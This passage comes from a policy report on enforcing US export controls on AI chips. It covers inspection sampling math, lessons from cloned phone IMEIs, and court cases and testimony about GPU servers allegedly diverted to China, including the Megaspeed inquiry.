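The term in parentheses is the chance that one check lands on a chip that is still there. If 10% of the chips are missing, the chance that 29 checks find none of the missing ones is 0.9^29, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. The size of the list hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample, so 29 checks work about as well for a million chips as for a thousand.

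This calculation assumes that checking a missing chip always exposes the fraud. If the inspector mistakes a replica or a copied label for the real thing nine times out of ten, each check has only a 1% chance of exposing the fraud (10% × 10%), and the chance of exposing it in 29 checks falls from 95% to about 25%. The table shows how many checks are needed to reach 95%.

| Share of chips missing | Every check on a missing chip exposes it | One such check in ten exposes it |
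| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,956 |

In the CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald used the formula for perfect checks to calculate how many inspections would give 90% confidence that smugglers had not taken 10,000 or more chips from a stock of 1 million. The answer is 229, or about 460 a year to have this confidence for any six-month period. They rounded this up to one chip in 2,000. If the stock grew to 10 million, 10,000 chips would be only 0.1% of it, and BIS would need around 5,000 checks a year. They estimated that mailing and handling would cost about $200 per chip. A full program would cost around $11 million a year, mostly for staff at 30 offices, who could inspect up to 30,000 chips.

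Shavit's formula allows for imperfect checks. Chips in the scheme save occasional traces of the models they train, and an inspector looks for traces of a forbidden training run. The formula multiplies the share of chips that took part by the probability that such a chip has saved a trace. With one trace every ten days on average, this probability is about 95% over a month, so the correction is small. A correction for forged labels could be much larger, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

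Inspectors who visit whole sites can cover more chips per check. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. These inspections would cost $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 each. BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods and has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia. A recent audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong, according to Parisa Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank.

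All these estimates treat the checks as independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the chance that the next succeeds. BIS can make the selection random by drawing the numbers itself and keeping them secret until the last moment, but it can't make the inspectors' mistakes independent, because those depend on how the diverter has prepared.

A competent diverter would use the same method to cover up every missing chip. Suppose there is a 10% chance that inspectors can recognize a particular kind of forged label. If they can't, they will accept every forgery of that kind. With 10% of chips missing, the chance of detection is just under 10% after 29 checks and still 10% after 299. The independence assumption would give 95% after 299 checks, because it treats each forgery as a new 10% chance for inspectors to recognize the method.

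Varying the kind of check therefore helps more than repeating the same one. If an inspector reads 29 labels, powers up five of the servers and recalls two GPUs, the diverter has to defeat three different kinds of check. Sampling from the list still cannot find chips that were never on it, however large the sample.

### What copied numbers did to phone registers

Mobile phone networks already face copied identifiers on a large scale. Each phone should have its own International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a 15-digit number that it transmits to the network. Bangladesh launched a national register of IMEIs on January 1, 2026. *Millions of ‘cloned handsets’ to remain active in Bangladesh despite NEIR rollout* (2026) reports that, within days, the government released data linking a single IMEI to more than 39 million devices over a decade.

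A simple format check would reject some of the bad numbers. DigiBanglaTech's *Nearly 40 Million Mobile Phones Under a Single IMEI Number!* (2026) lists 1.95 million devices under a number with only 12 digits and 586,331 under "0". Another number, with 1.76 million devices, has 14 digits. It could be a real IMEI without its final check digit, in which case a format check might accept the copies.

The totals probably overstate the number of phones in use. Prothom Alo's *NEIR* reports that many people found 30 or 40 phones listed under their names. An official explained that network operators had uploaded more than three billion records, including old ones, and that the system had given them the current date. A chip registry that began with years of sales records could easily have the same problem.

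Dhaka Tribune's *NEIR uncovers massive use of clone, fake IMEI phones across networks* (2026) reports that the Bangladeshi authorities marked the fake and duplicate numbers "grey" and left the phones working to avoid sudden disruption. The register shows that phones share a number but not which of them had it first, and blocking the number would cut off all of them. In India, the government's *Sanchar Saathi CEIR Dashboard* advises buyers to look up a phone's IMEI before paying and to avoid the phone if the result is "duplicate". The dashboard also counts about 5.8 million blocked phones and 3.6 million traced ones, so a register can be useful even though some phones have copied numbers.

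BIS would find fewer duplicate serial numbers among AI chips than network operators find among phones, but it could investigate every one, because AI chips are far fewer and more expensive than phones. Phones transmit their IMEIs whenever they connect to a network, so two phones with the same number soon show up in the operators' records. A GPU doesn't report to any registry by itself. If a diverter puts a copied label on a replica in Malaysia and runs the original in China, the registry has only the Malaysian entry, which matches the replica's label.

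## What do the criminal cases show about where the paper trail breaks?

Between November 2025 and December 2026, US prosecutors made public four large cases about AI chips that allegedly went to China. The cases are in federal courts in Tampa, Houston, New York and Los Angeles. The court papers describe specific orders, what the buyers told the sellers, and which records were false.

Much of this is still accusation, made in complaints and indictments. The law presumes defendants innocent unless they plead guilty or a court convicts them.

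| Court | Defendants | Latest reported status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampa | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | Charged (November 2025) |
| Houston | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Pleaded guilty (October 2025) |
| Houston | Benlin Yuan, Fanyue Gong | Charged; pleaded not guilty (early 2026) |
| New York | Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Pleaded guilty (October 2026) |
| New York | Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Charged; pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial (December 2026) |
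| New York | Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Charged; at large (December 2026) |
| Los Angeles | Greg Lui | Charged and arrested (October 2026) |

Some of the older entries may be out of date. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US cases. It also mentioned judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but didn't say which cases they were in.

Sun and Lui are easy to mix up because Sun pleaded guilty a week after Lui's arrest. Sun was a contractor linked to Super Micro, and his case is in New York. Lui owns a computer company in California, and prosecutors have not accused him of any part in the New York scheme. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) adds to the confusion by quoting an official on "staged dummy servers", in a statement almost the same as one the Justice Department published in March about the New York case.

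### Tampa: a realtor that bought GPUs

Four hundred A100s allegedly went to China through Janford Realtor, a fake real estate company. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Ho and Li owned and controlled Janford, which never took part in a real estate transaction. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the indictment, Ho, Chen and Li allegedly found customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and another US company. Raymond allegedly supplied GPUs through his own electronics company in Alabama.

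Prosecutors describe four exports. Two of them sent the A100s through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors say the defendants used fake contracts and other false paperwork, lied about where the GPUs were going, and never applied for a license. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million by wire from China.

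Any supplier could have asked why a realtor needed data center GPUs. An order that does not fit the customer's line of business is one of BIS's long-standing red flags. Ho may have realized the company's name was a problem. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that in May, six months before the arrests, he tried to change it to "Janford AI Solutions Realty".

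But the question only helps if the supplier is honest. Prosecutors say Raymond was one of the conspirators. If they are right, the person who should have questioned the customer already knew the answer, and even a complete file of customer checks at Raymond's company would have been worthless.

The Justice Department did not explain how investigators found Janford. They intervened in time to stop the last two exports but not the A100s.

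### Houston: a domestic sale that became an export

The Houston investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, offers firmer evidence because Hsu, who did much of the buying, has pleaded guilty. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, quotes Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, as saying that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources".

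The Wire China used the court documents to reconstruct individual orders placed with Lenovo, which supplies Nvidia chips from a distribution center in North Carolina. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs each, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November, a logistics company collected the boards, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

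Lenovo calls this "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that lied about its identity and its compliance with the rules. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Because the sale was domestic, Lenovo didn't have to apply for a license or make an export filing. Lenovo had Hsu's statement that the GPUs would stay in the country, while the logistics company had a waybill for Singapore. Each record could look normal by itself, and nobody had a routine reason to compare them. BIS can look up export filings, but it doesn't receive the statements that customers make to domestic sellers.

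The price would not have given Lenovo much reason for suspicion either. If each board carried eight GPUs, Hsu paid about $22,500 per GPU, then about $23,000 in the next order. Lenovo could have asked how a company with hardly any assets was paying for these orders. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the study of verification methods, told The Wire China that the question was whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. Lenovo says its compliance program is rigorous and that it has cooperated fully with the authorities.

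The payment records were more accurate than the shipping papers. On January 15, 2025, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. Hsu told Lenovo the order was for an AI company in Thailand. Somebody who saw both transfers could have guessed who the customer was, but Lenovo saw only the second. In all, Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China, some of it through intermediaries in several countries.

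Looking up Fortune Global's registered owner would not have helped much, because the records listed one individual as the sole owner. The Wire China linked the company to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company, after finding that Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address and that one of its suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Lenovo also could not have screened Fortune Global without knowing it existed.

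In February 2025, BIS agents detained the first 32 boards of the new order in Atlanta as Hsu tried to export them. Prosecutors allege that the group then used warehouses around New York, where workers under Gong's direction covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Shipping papers described the GPUs as adapters or generic computer parts. Investigators found five shipments to these warehouses and say the relabeled goods went to Canada, then probably to China.

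Relabeling made the boxes match the false papers, so an officer who opened a carton and compared its label with the declaration might have found no discrepancy. The boards presumably still stored their serial numbers, but the officer would have had to install a board in a suitable server to read them.

At least the warehouse part of the case came to light through a tip. In early May 2025, agents "received information" about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent an undercover agent and then quietly removed the GPUs. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them, and a person connected with Fortune Global offered the agent $1 million for their return. Yuan allegedly organized a team to inspect the goods before the payment. The inspectors opened boxes marked SANDKYAN and compared the contents with photographs that showed Nvidia's labels. If the allegations are correct,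 the smugglers privately kept an accurate record of goods they had misidentified to everyone else.

Grunewald attributes the tip to somebody's good will, and he points to a bill in Congress that would give people a better incentive to report export violations. The tip also exposed more than one supplier, because a Massachusetts vendor had sent two of the loads to the New Jersey warehouse.

Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten his sentence, according to Covering Katy News. His sentencing date was February 18, 2026. His plea is good evidence that he lied to Lenovo, but it does not prove the charges against Gong and Yuan.

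### New York: a real customer with the wrong end use

In *United States v. Liaw*, prosecutors accuse people inside the manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes Liaw as a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of a US server maker, and Chang as a general manager in its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the server maker, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

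Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained B200s, H100s and H200s, and nobody had a license to send them there.

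Company-1 paid Super Micro roughly $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often describe the case as a $2.5 billion diversion, but prosecutors do not claim that every server went to China. They give a figure for the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that servers worth at least $510 million went there.

Many of the documents for these sales would have been accurate. Company-1 ordered the servers, Super Micro sold them to it, and the deliveries arrived. An auditor could have matched the orders, invoices and waybills without finding an error. The alleged lie was that Company-1 would use the servers itself, and the defendants supported it with false records and communications.

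As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put some shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They also accuse Chang of controlling access during audits, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space.

If this is true, the customer checks raised concerns, and senior people inside the company overrode them. BIS advises sellers to give staff a way to report doubts to a responsible senior official, but that is little use if the official is part of the scheme. Relying on leases is a more ordinary weakness, because a customer can forge a lease more easily than it can get a real data center to confirm, when the seller calls, that it has room for thousands of servers.

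Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the company was itself a victim of deception, and independent directors opened an investigation. In August, Super Micro said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors announced a new indictment that added Shao (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). It charges Shao, Liaw and Chang with one count each of conspiring to violate the export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States (Inquisitr, *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers*, 2026).

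In the new charges, prosecutors say Shao used his companies as fronts to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and for customers in China. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, another of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. An ownership check that identified Shao as the owner should therefore have been enough to stop a sale.

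### The replica servers

In the New York case, forged documents alone could not hide the alleged scheme, because people were coming to look at the servers Company-1 was supposed to have. Prosecutors say the defendants showed these visitors "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies. They allegedly used thousands of them at the sites where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases, after the real servers had left for China.

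Super Micro's own compliance team carried out one of the inspections in August 2025 and counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. The Justice Department has published photographs from an audit that same month, showing replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. EconoTimes also reports an allegation that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

The US Commerce Department planned another inspection for December 2025, a post-shipment verification in which officials check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for it by putting labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes, and packing the replicas in Super Micro's own cartons. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented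 the buyer.

The alleged fakes included the machines, their labels, the data center leases and the identity of a person in the room. The inspectors would have relied on the number of boxes, the appearance of the equipment, the serial numbers and the answers of the people they met, all of which the side under inspection supplied. Super Micro and the Commerce Department could bring their own list of serial numbers, but this would have helped only if the replicas had the wrong numbers. The alleged conspirators presumably used the right ones, since they had once had the real servers.

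Super Micro's count of 2,107 replicas gave no more protection than checking one would have, because whoever counted them couldn't tell a replica from a real server. An inspector could instead have picked one server at random, plugged it in and run a program on it.

This test was inconvenient in a warehouse, which may not have the power or cooling to run an AI server, so a request to switch one on can seem unreasonable. But the sight of 2,107 boxed servers should have raised doubts. AI servers are expensive and newer models soon overtake them, so a company with customers waiting would not normally leave that many in storage. If they were all eight-GPU B200 servers, they would have needed almost 30 megawatts at full load. The inspectors could have asked which site had that much power available for them, and visited it.

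The count also looks low for $2.5 billion in purchases, since each of the 2,107 servers would have had to cost almost $1.2 million. In the Los Angeles case, the defendant allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Servers with newer chips cost more, and Company-1 may have declared other sites or bought more servers after the audit. Still, even a genuine count of 2,107 would probably have left much of the spending unexplained. Inspectors need a complete list of what the buyer should have, including goods the buyer says are elsewhere.

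After the 2024 reports of copied Super Micro serial numbers, anyone planning the August audit had reason to treat a sticker as weak evidence.

The August replicas seem to have fooled Super Micro's team, since it recorded them as servers. The Justice Department says the defendants tried to pass the Commerce Department's inspection but does not give the result. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker at work before that inspection. According to EconoTimes, the indictment dates one recording to December 18, the day before the inspection. A camera that runs all the time records preparations that inspectors who arrive by appointment do not see. Prosecutors have not explained how they first learned of the scheme or whether the footage helped.

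Sun's guilty plea makes the episode more credible. He entered it on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count, which was not in the original indictment, would fit the preparations for the Commerce Department's inspection, though the reports do not connect them.

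EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, a month after the plea, and reports that the agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask him. The court is due to sentence him on September 8, 2027. His plea does not settle whether Liaw or Chang knew about the replicas.

### Los Angeles: an accurate packing list

Lui's company, EarthMade Computer, bought servers in the United States and allegedly sent more than $300 million worth to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Lui faces charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. An FBI official also alleges, in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government.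 No court has ruled on either allegation.

Prosecutors say that Lui and others gave the US manufacturers false documents naming permitted end users and destinations. In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered the 27 servers mentioned above and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to IANS, however, the packing list for that shipment accurately indicated that the servers contained controlled GPUs that could not go to China without a license.

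The alleged scheme did not require disguising the servers, because an accurate description would not have stopped the shipment. At the time, sellers could send such servers to Malaysia without a license if the end user and end use were permitted, so BIS had no license application to review. The Houston smugglers disguised their GPUs after agents had detained a shipment, when accurate labels had become risky.

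In March 2024, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had been sent on to a buyer in China. The grand jury indicted Lui two and a half years later, in September 2026. Neither Kovar nor IANS explains why the official was asking, or when American investigators obtained the email. If the official did not pass the message on, the case would illustrate how much BIS depends on foreign governments to learn what happens after delivery.

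The payments were also unusual. Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, which would normally be paid to move servers rather than buy hundreds of them. EarthMade's bank could have noticed this, but the manufacturers that sold to EarthMade probably could not, because they saw only EarthMade's payments to them.

### Another case, in Taiwan

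EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on August 24, 2026. The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. EconoTimes gives few details about the case.

If the other 56 servers were at their declared site, an inspector there would have faced a different test from the one in New York. An inspector shown only a few of those 56 would have seen real, working machines, so the inspector would have had to choose which servers to see. With 74 of 130 missing, an inspector who asked for three at random would have had about a 92% chance of picking at least one missing server.

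### Where the records broke

The table compares the false records in the four US cases. Hsu has admitted falsifying shipping papers, and Sun has pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The rest are allegations.

| Break | Tampa | Houston | New York | Los Angeles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False buyer | A realtor in name only | A shell company buying for customers in China | A pass-through company buying for customers in China | A computer company buying for customers in China |
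| False end use | Fake contracts | Invented end users in the US and Thailand | Records naming Company-1 as end user; false leases | Documents naming permitted end users |
| False goods description | No details given | "Adapters"; an invented brand | Unmarked boxes | None reported; one packing list was accurate |
| False destination | Lies about where the GPUs were going | US or third-country customers | Company-1's sites in Southeast Asia | Malaysia and Singapore |
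| False inspection | None reported | None reported | Replica servers with serial-number labels | None reported |

In every case, the seller's file was wrong about the buyer or the end user before the goods moved. Later documents could repeat the error, so more paperwork of the same kind would not fix it.

False goods descriptions and false inspections were less common, and diverters seem to have used them in response to particular checks. In Houston, the relabeling followed a detention at the border. In New York, the diverters used the replicas because Super Micro and the Commerce Department wanted to see the servers. The other cases include no reported inspections of deliveries, so the conspirators had none to fake. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that some diverters would adapt if BIS or the manufacturers inspected more often.

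### What a sample of caught diverters leaves out

The cases do not show how often any of these checks fails, because they leave out diversions that nobody discovered and attempts that ended when a seller questioned the order and refused it. A false end-user statement appears in case after case partly because the cases start with sales that went through. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many suspicious orders sellers turned down and how many inspections found everything in place.

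The sample also favors diversions with a strong US connection. In all four cases, US companies sold the hardware or had assembled much of it in the United States, which gave investigators witnesses, bank records and suspects they could arrest. They would have much less to work with if a server were built in Taiwan and sold by a Singaporean reseller to a Malaysian company. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but the Houston scheme ran through the United States, where law enforcement is more active. He asked how many similar schemes there were.

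False documents may also be overrepresented in criminal cases. Prosecutors have to show that a defendant knew the export was illegal, and a forged contract or an invented end user is good evidence of that. A reseller who asks no questions and ships to whoever pays leaves less evidence to show a jury.

The cases also become public long after the conduct they describe. Prosecutors charged Liaw about ten months after the spring 2025 shipments, and Lui was indicted more than two years after his 27 servers left. Nearly all the conduct predates the November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. Diverters who have changed their methods since then are unlikely to appear in court papers for another year or two.

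## Why did checks on Megaspeed fail to settle where its chips were?

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that buys servers with Nvidia GPUs and rents out their computing power. It traded openly, unlike the fake realtor in Tampa, and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. Nvidia reviewed the company before approving it, US officials checked its deliveries, and Nvidia later sent staff to its sites. By December 2026, nobody had publicly accounted for all its chips. US prosecutors alleged that three men had diverted servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that to the best of his knowledge the company had diverted none.

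### A customer with no revenue

Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today.

On December 2, 2026, two House committees asked Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, about that review. An aide pointed out that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. Teter agreed that the review "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

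The lack of revenue was weak evidence by itself, since a company a few days old would have little or none. The change of ownership deserved more attention. BIS did not publish its red flags for AI chips until May 2025, but Nvidia could ask who owned its customer without that list.

Nvidia could also have asked who would pay for the servers. A company with no revenue has to get that money from investors, lenders or its own customers. Prosecutors now allege that Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the Chinese executive added to the New York case in December, financed purchases for Megaspeed. If they are right, tracing the money could have led to him, though he may not yet have been involved in 2023.

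### Who had records of the chips?

Megaspeed bought finished systems from server makers rather than chips from Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026). A Malaysian subsidiary, SpeedMatrix, imported chips into Malaysia, and Megaspeed rented space for its hardware in data centers that other companies ran.

The records were therefore spread among several parties. Nvidia knew what it had sold to each server maker, the server makers knew what they had sold to Megaspeed, Malaysian customs had the import declarations, and the data center operators knew what was in their buildings. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarizes testimony in which Teter confirmed that Nvidia can also see who its server makers' customers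 are.

Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The gap could exist without any diversion, for example if some server makers reported late or not at all. But an inspector who checked Megaspeed's chips against Nvidia's count could have accounted for every chip in it and still not known about the other 50,000.

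### What did US officials check?

The US government began investigating possible diversion by Megaspeed in May 2024. Late that year, the Commerce Department carried out post-shipment verifications, the same kind of check it later planned in the New York case. Teter testified that Nvidia knew about the checks, but this does not show that Huang personally knew. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes him as claiming to lack basic knowledge of Megaspeed.

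The checks evidently did not satisfy investigators, because in May 2025 the Commerce Department formally asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. US and Singaporean officials also made a joint on-site check that year and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's police found no offense, although investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The police were presumably looking for breaches of Singaporean law, which SpeedMatrix might not have broken even if it had imported servers into Malaysia and sent them on to China.

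The inquiry then reportedly stalled, according to a New York Times account summarized in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). In late summer 2025, Teter had called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for chip controls, to ask whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. The order of events does not prove that the call caused the halt. In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of releasing details of an ongoing investigation, partly to "address inaccurate information", but that phrase might refer to reports other than the Times account.

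### The boxes Nvidia could not open

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its own inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the hardware that had been missing from its earlier account, but it didn't say how many chips it found there.

Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. There could be innocent reasons for this. Megaspeed might have moved its servers after the visit or rented the space through another company. Nvidia declined to comment. Asking operators is an easy check, and here it cast doubt on part of Nvidia's list.

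Nvidia's staff could not complete their inspection of one site in Malaysia. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let them look inside certain boxes. Forlini suggests that the boxes may have contained finished servers with Nvidia chips.

Teter had given a fuller account the day before. He recalled his staff telling him that Megaspeed had said Nvidia's people could not open crates because the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026) quotes his reaction: "I wanted our people to be able to get in there and see everything."

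Teter's account of the Malaysian inspection is third-hand. The refusal to open crates that it describes did not show that anything was missing, because an honest company might also refuse if a government had told it to keep them closed. Malaysian officials could have confirmed whether they gave such an order.

Someone who visits a warehouse of closed crates can count them, weigh a few, and compare the labels with the packing lists. These checks can show that the right number of plausible crates was there that day, but not that the servers are inside, that they work, or that they are the ones on the invoice. In the New York case, prosecutors allege that non-working replicas were in Super Micro's own cartons.

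If Nvidia had opened only about 30 of the crates and tested the servers inside, it would very probably have detected a fraud that affected a tenth of the crates. This would have worked only if Megaspeed had let Nvidia choose which crates to open.

Nvidia's mid-November statement is hard to reconcile with this episode. If its staff had been unable to open the crates by October, when Teter says he reacted, then by mid-November either they had looked inside or Nvidia was vouching for hardware that nobody had seen. Teter's testimony was much weaker than a claim that everything was in place. He said that his team had not physically verified every GPU, and that he could not rule out small-scale diversion or diversion after the visits.

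It is also unclear how small "small-scale" is. Teter did not know whether even 50 missing Blackwell GPUs would have made Nvidia suspect diversion. If 50 GPUs were missing from a stock of 17,544, 100 error-free random checks would have only about a 25% chance of including one of them, and a 95% chance would require about 1,050 checks. An ordinary site visit can reveal a large diversion but will probably miss a small one unless the inspectors check every serial number against a complete list.

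### When did Nvidia stop selling?

Nvidia has an internal "no-sell" (or "no-ship") list of companies it will not supply. Nvidia, its executives and the US government have given three different dates for when Nvidia added Megaspeed to it.

| Source | Date of the block | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia spokespeople, November 2026 | June 2025 | Statements to newspapers |
| Justice and Commerce departments, November 2026 | June 2025 | Published timeline |
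| Teter, December 2, 2026 | October 2025 | Sworn testimony about his own order |
| Huang, December 3, 2026 | July 2025 | Senate testimony after a briefing |

October is the best-supported date for the block. Teter gave the order himself, connected it with a particular event, and said he was "certain" of it. He also testified that Nvidia had not told the government that the block happened in June, and suggested that officials may have "read it in the reporting". If so, the government's June date is not independent evidence. Huang's date deserves little weight because, two days before giving it, he could not say when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

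A restriction in June is still possible. Teter also said, "I'm only sure that we did it in October", so there may have been an earlier restriction that he did not remember or did not order. Nvidia's records should settle whether there was one. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked for everything Nvidia has on Megaspeed, including emails and compliance reports.

The executives also disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Teter testified that he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted it, while Huang testified that he learned of it "quite a bit later". Accounts of the reason for the block differ too. A person familiar with the call told Bloomberg that in about August 2026, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang. Under oath, he instead cited the refused inspection, which,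 unlike the bad publicity, suggests that hardware might be missing.

The result of the inspection may not have reached anyone who could have used it. According to The Straits Times, Teter said that Nvidia did not tell the US government about the block. The committee's summary is narrower and mentions only that Nvidia did not report a block in June. Teter also said that Nvidia does not automatically tell server makers when it adds a company to the list. So a server maker could have kept selling to Megaspeed without knowing that Nvidia had stopped.

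### Imports after the block

In November 2025, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia, according to Bloomberg's analysis of trade records. The GB300 combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own processor. The chips were worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. If Bloomberg counted each GPU as one chip, they would fill about 244 racks of 72 GPUs each.

These imports came after all three dates for the block. An Nvidia spokesman said the Commerce Department had since allowed the company to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but $787 million in one month seems far too much for repairs. More likely, server makers delivered the systems. They may have bought the GPUs and accepted the orders before the block. This is easier to believe if Nvidia imposed the block in October, a few weeks before the imports, than if it did so in June, which would mean that deliveries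 continued for five months afterward.

The imports also mean that Megaspeed was still receiving a lot of hardware by the time of the block, though Huang said it was a small customer by then. These could both be true if Megaspeed was small compared with Nvidia's total sales, or if it bought little directly.

Teter acknowledged that Nvidia has a responsibility not to supply a server maker if it knows the server maker will sell to a cloud company that is diverting chips. A no-sell list can help only if server makers know who is on it. Otherwise it stops only Nvidia's direct sales, which were probably a small part of Megaspeed's purchases.

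Customs records are useful because Nvidia did not create them and could not have left anything out, but they record only a chip's arrival in Malaysia. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that a year later, on November 13, 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to determine whether any chips that SpeedMatrix had imported had left the country. The ministry also said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or SpeedMatrix, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Comparing import and export declarations would reveal servers exported under their real description, but probably not any declared as "computer parts".

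### Blacklisting and the new indictment

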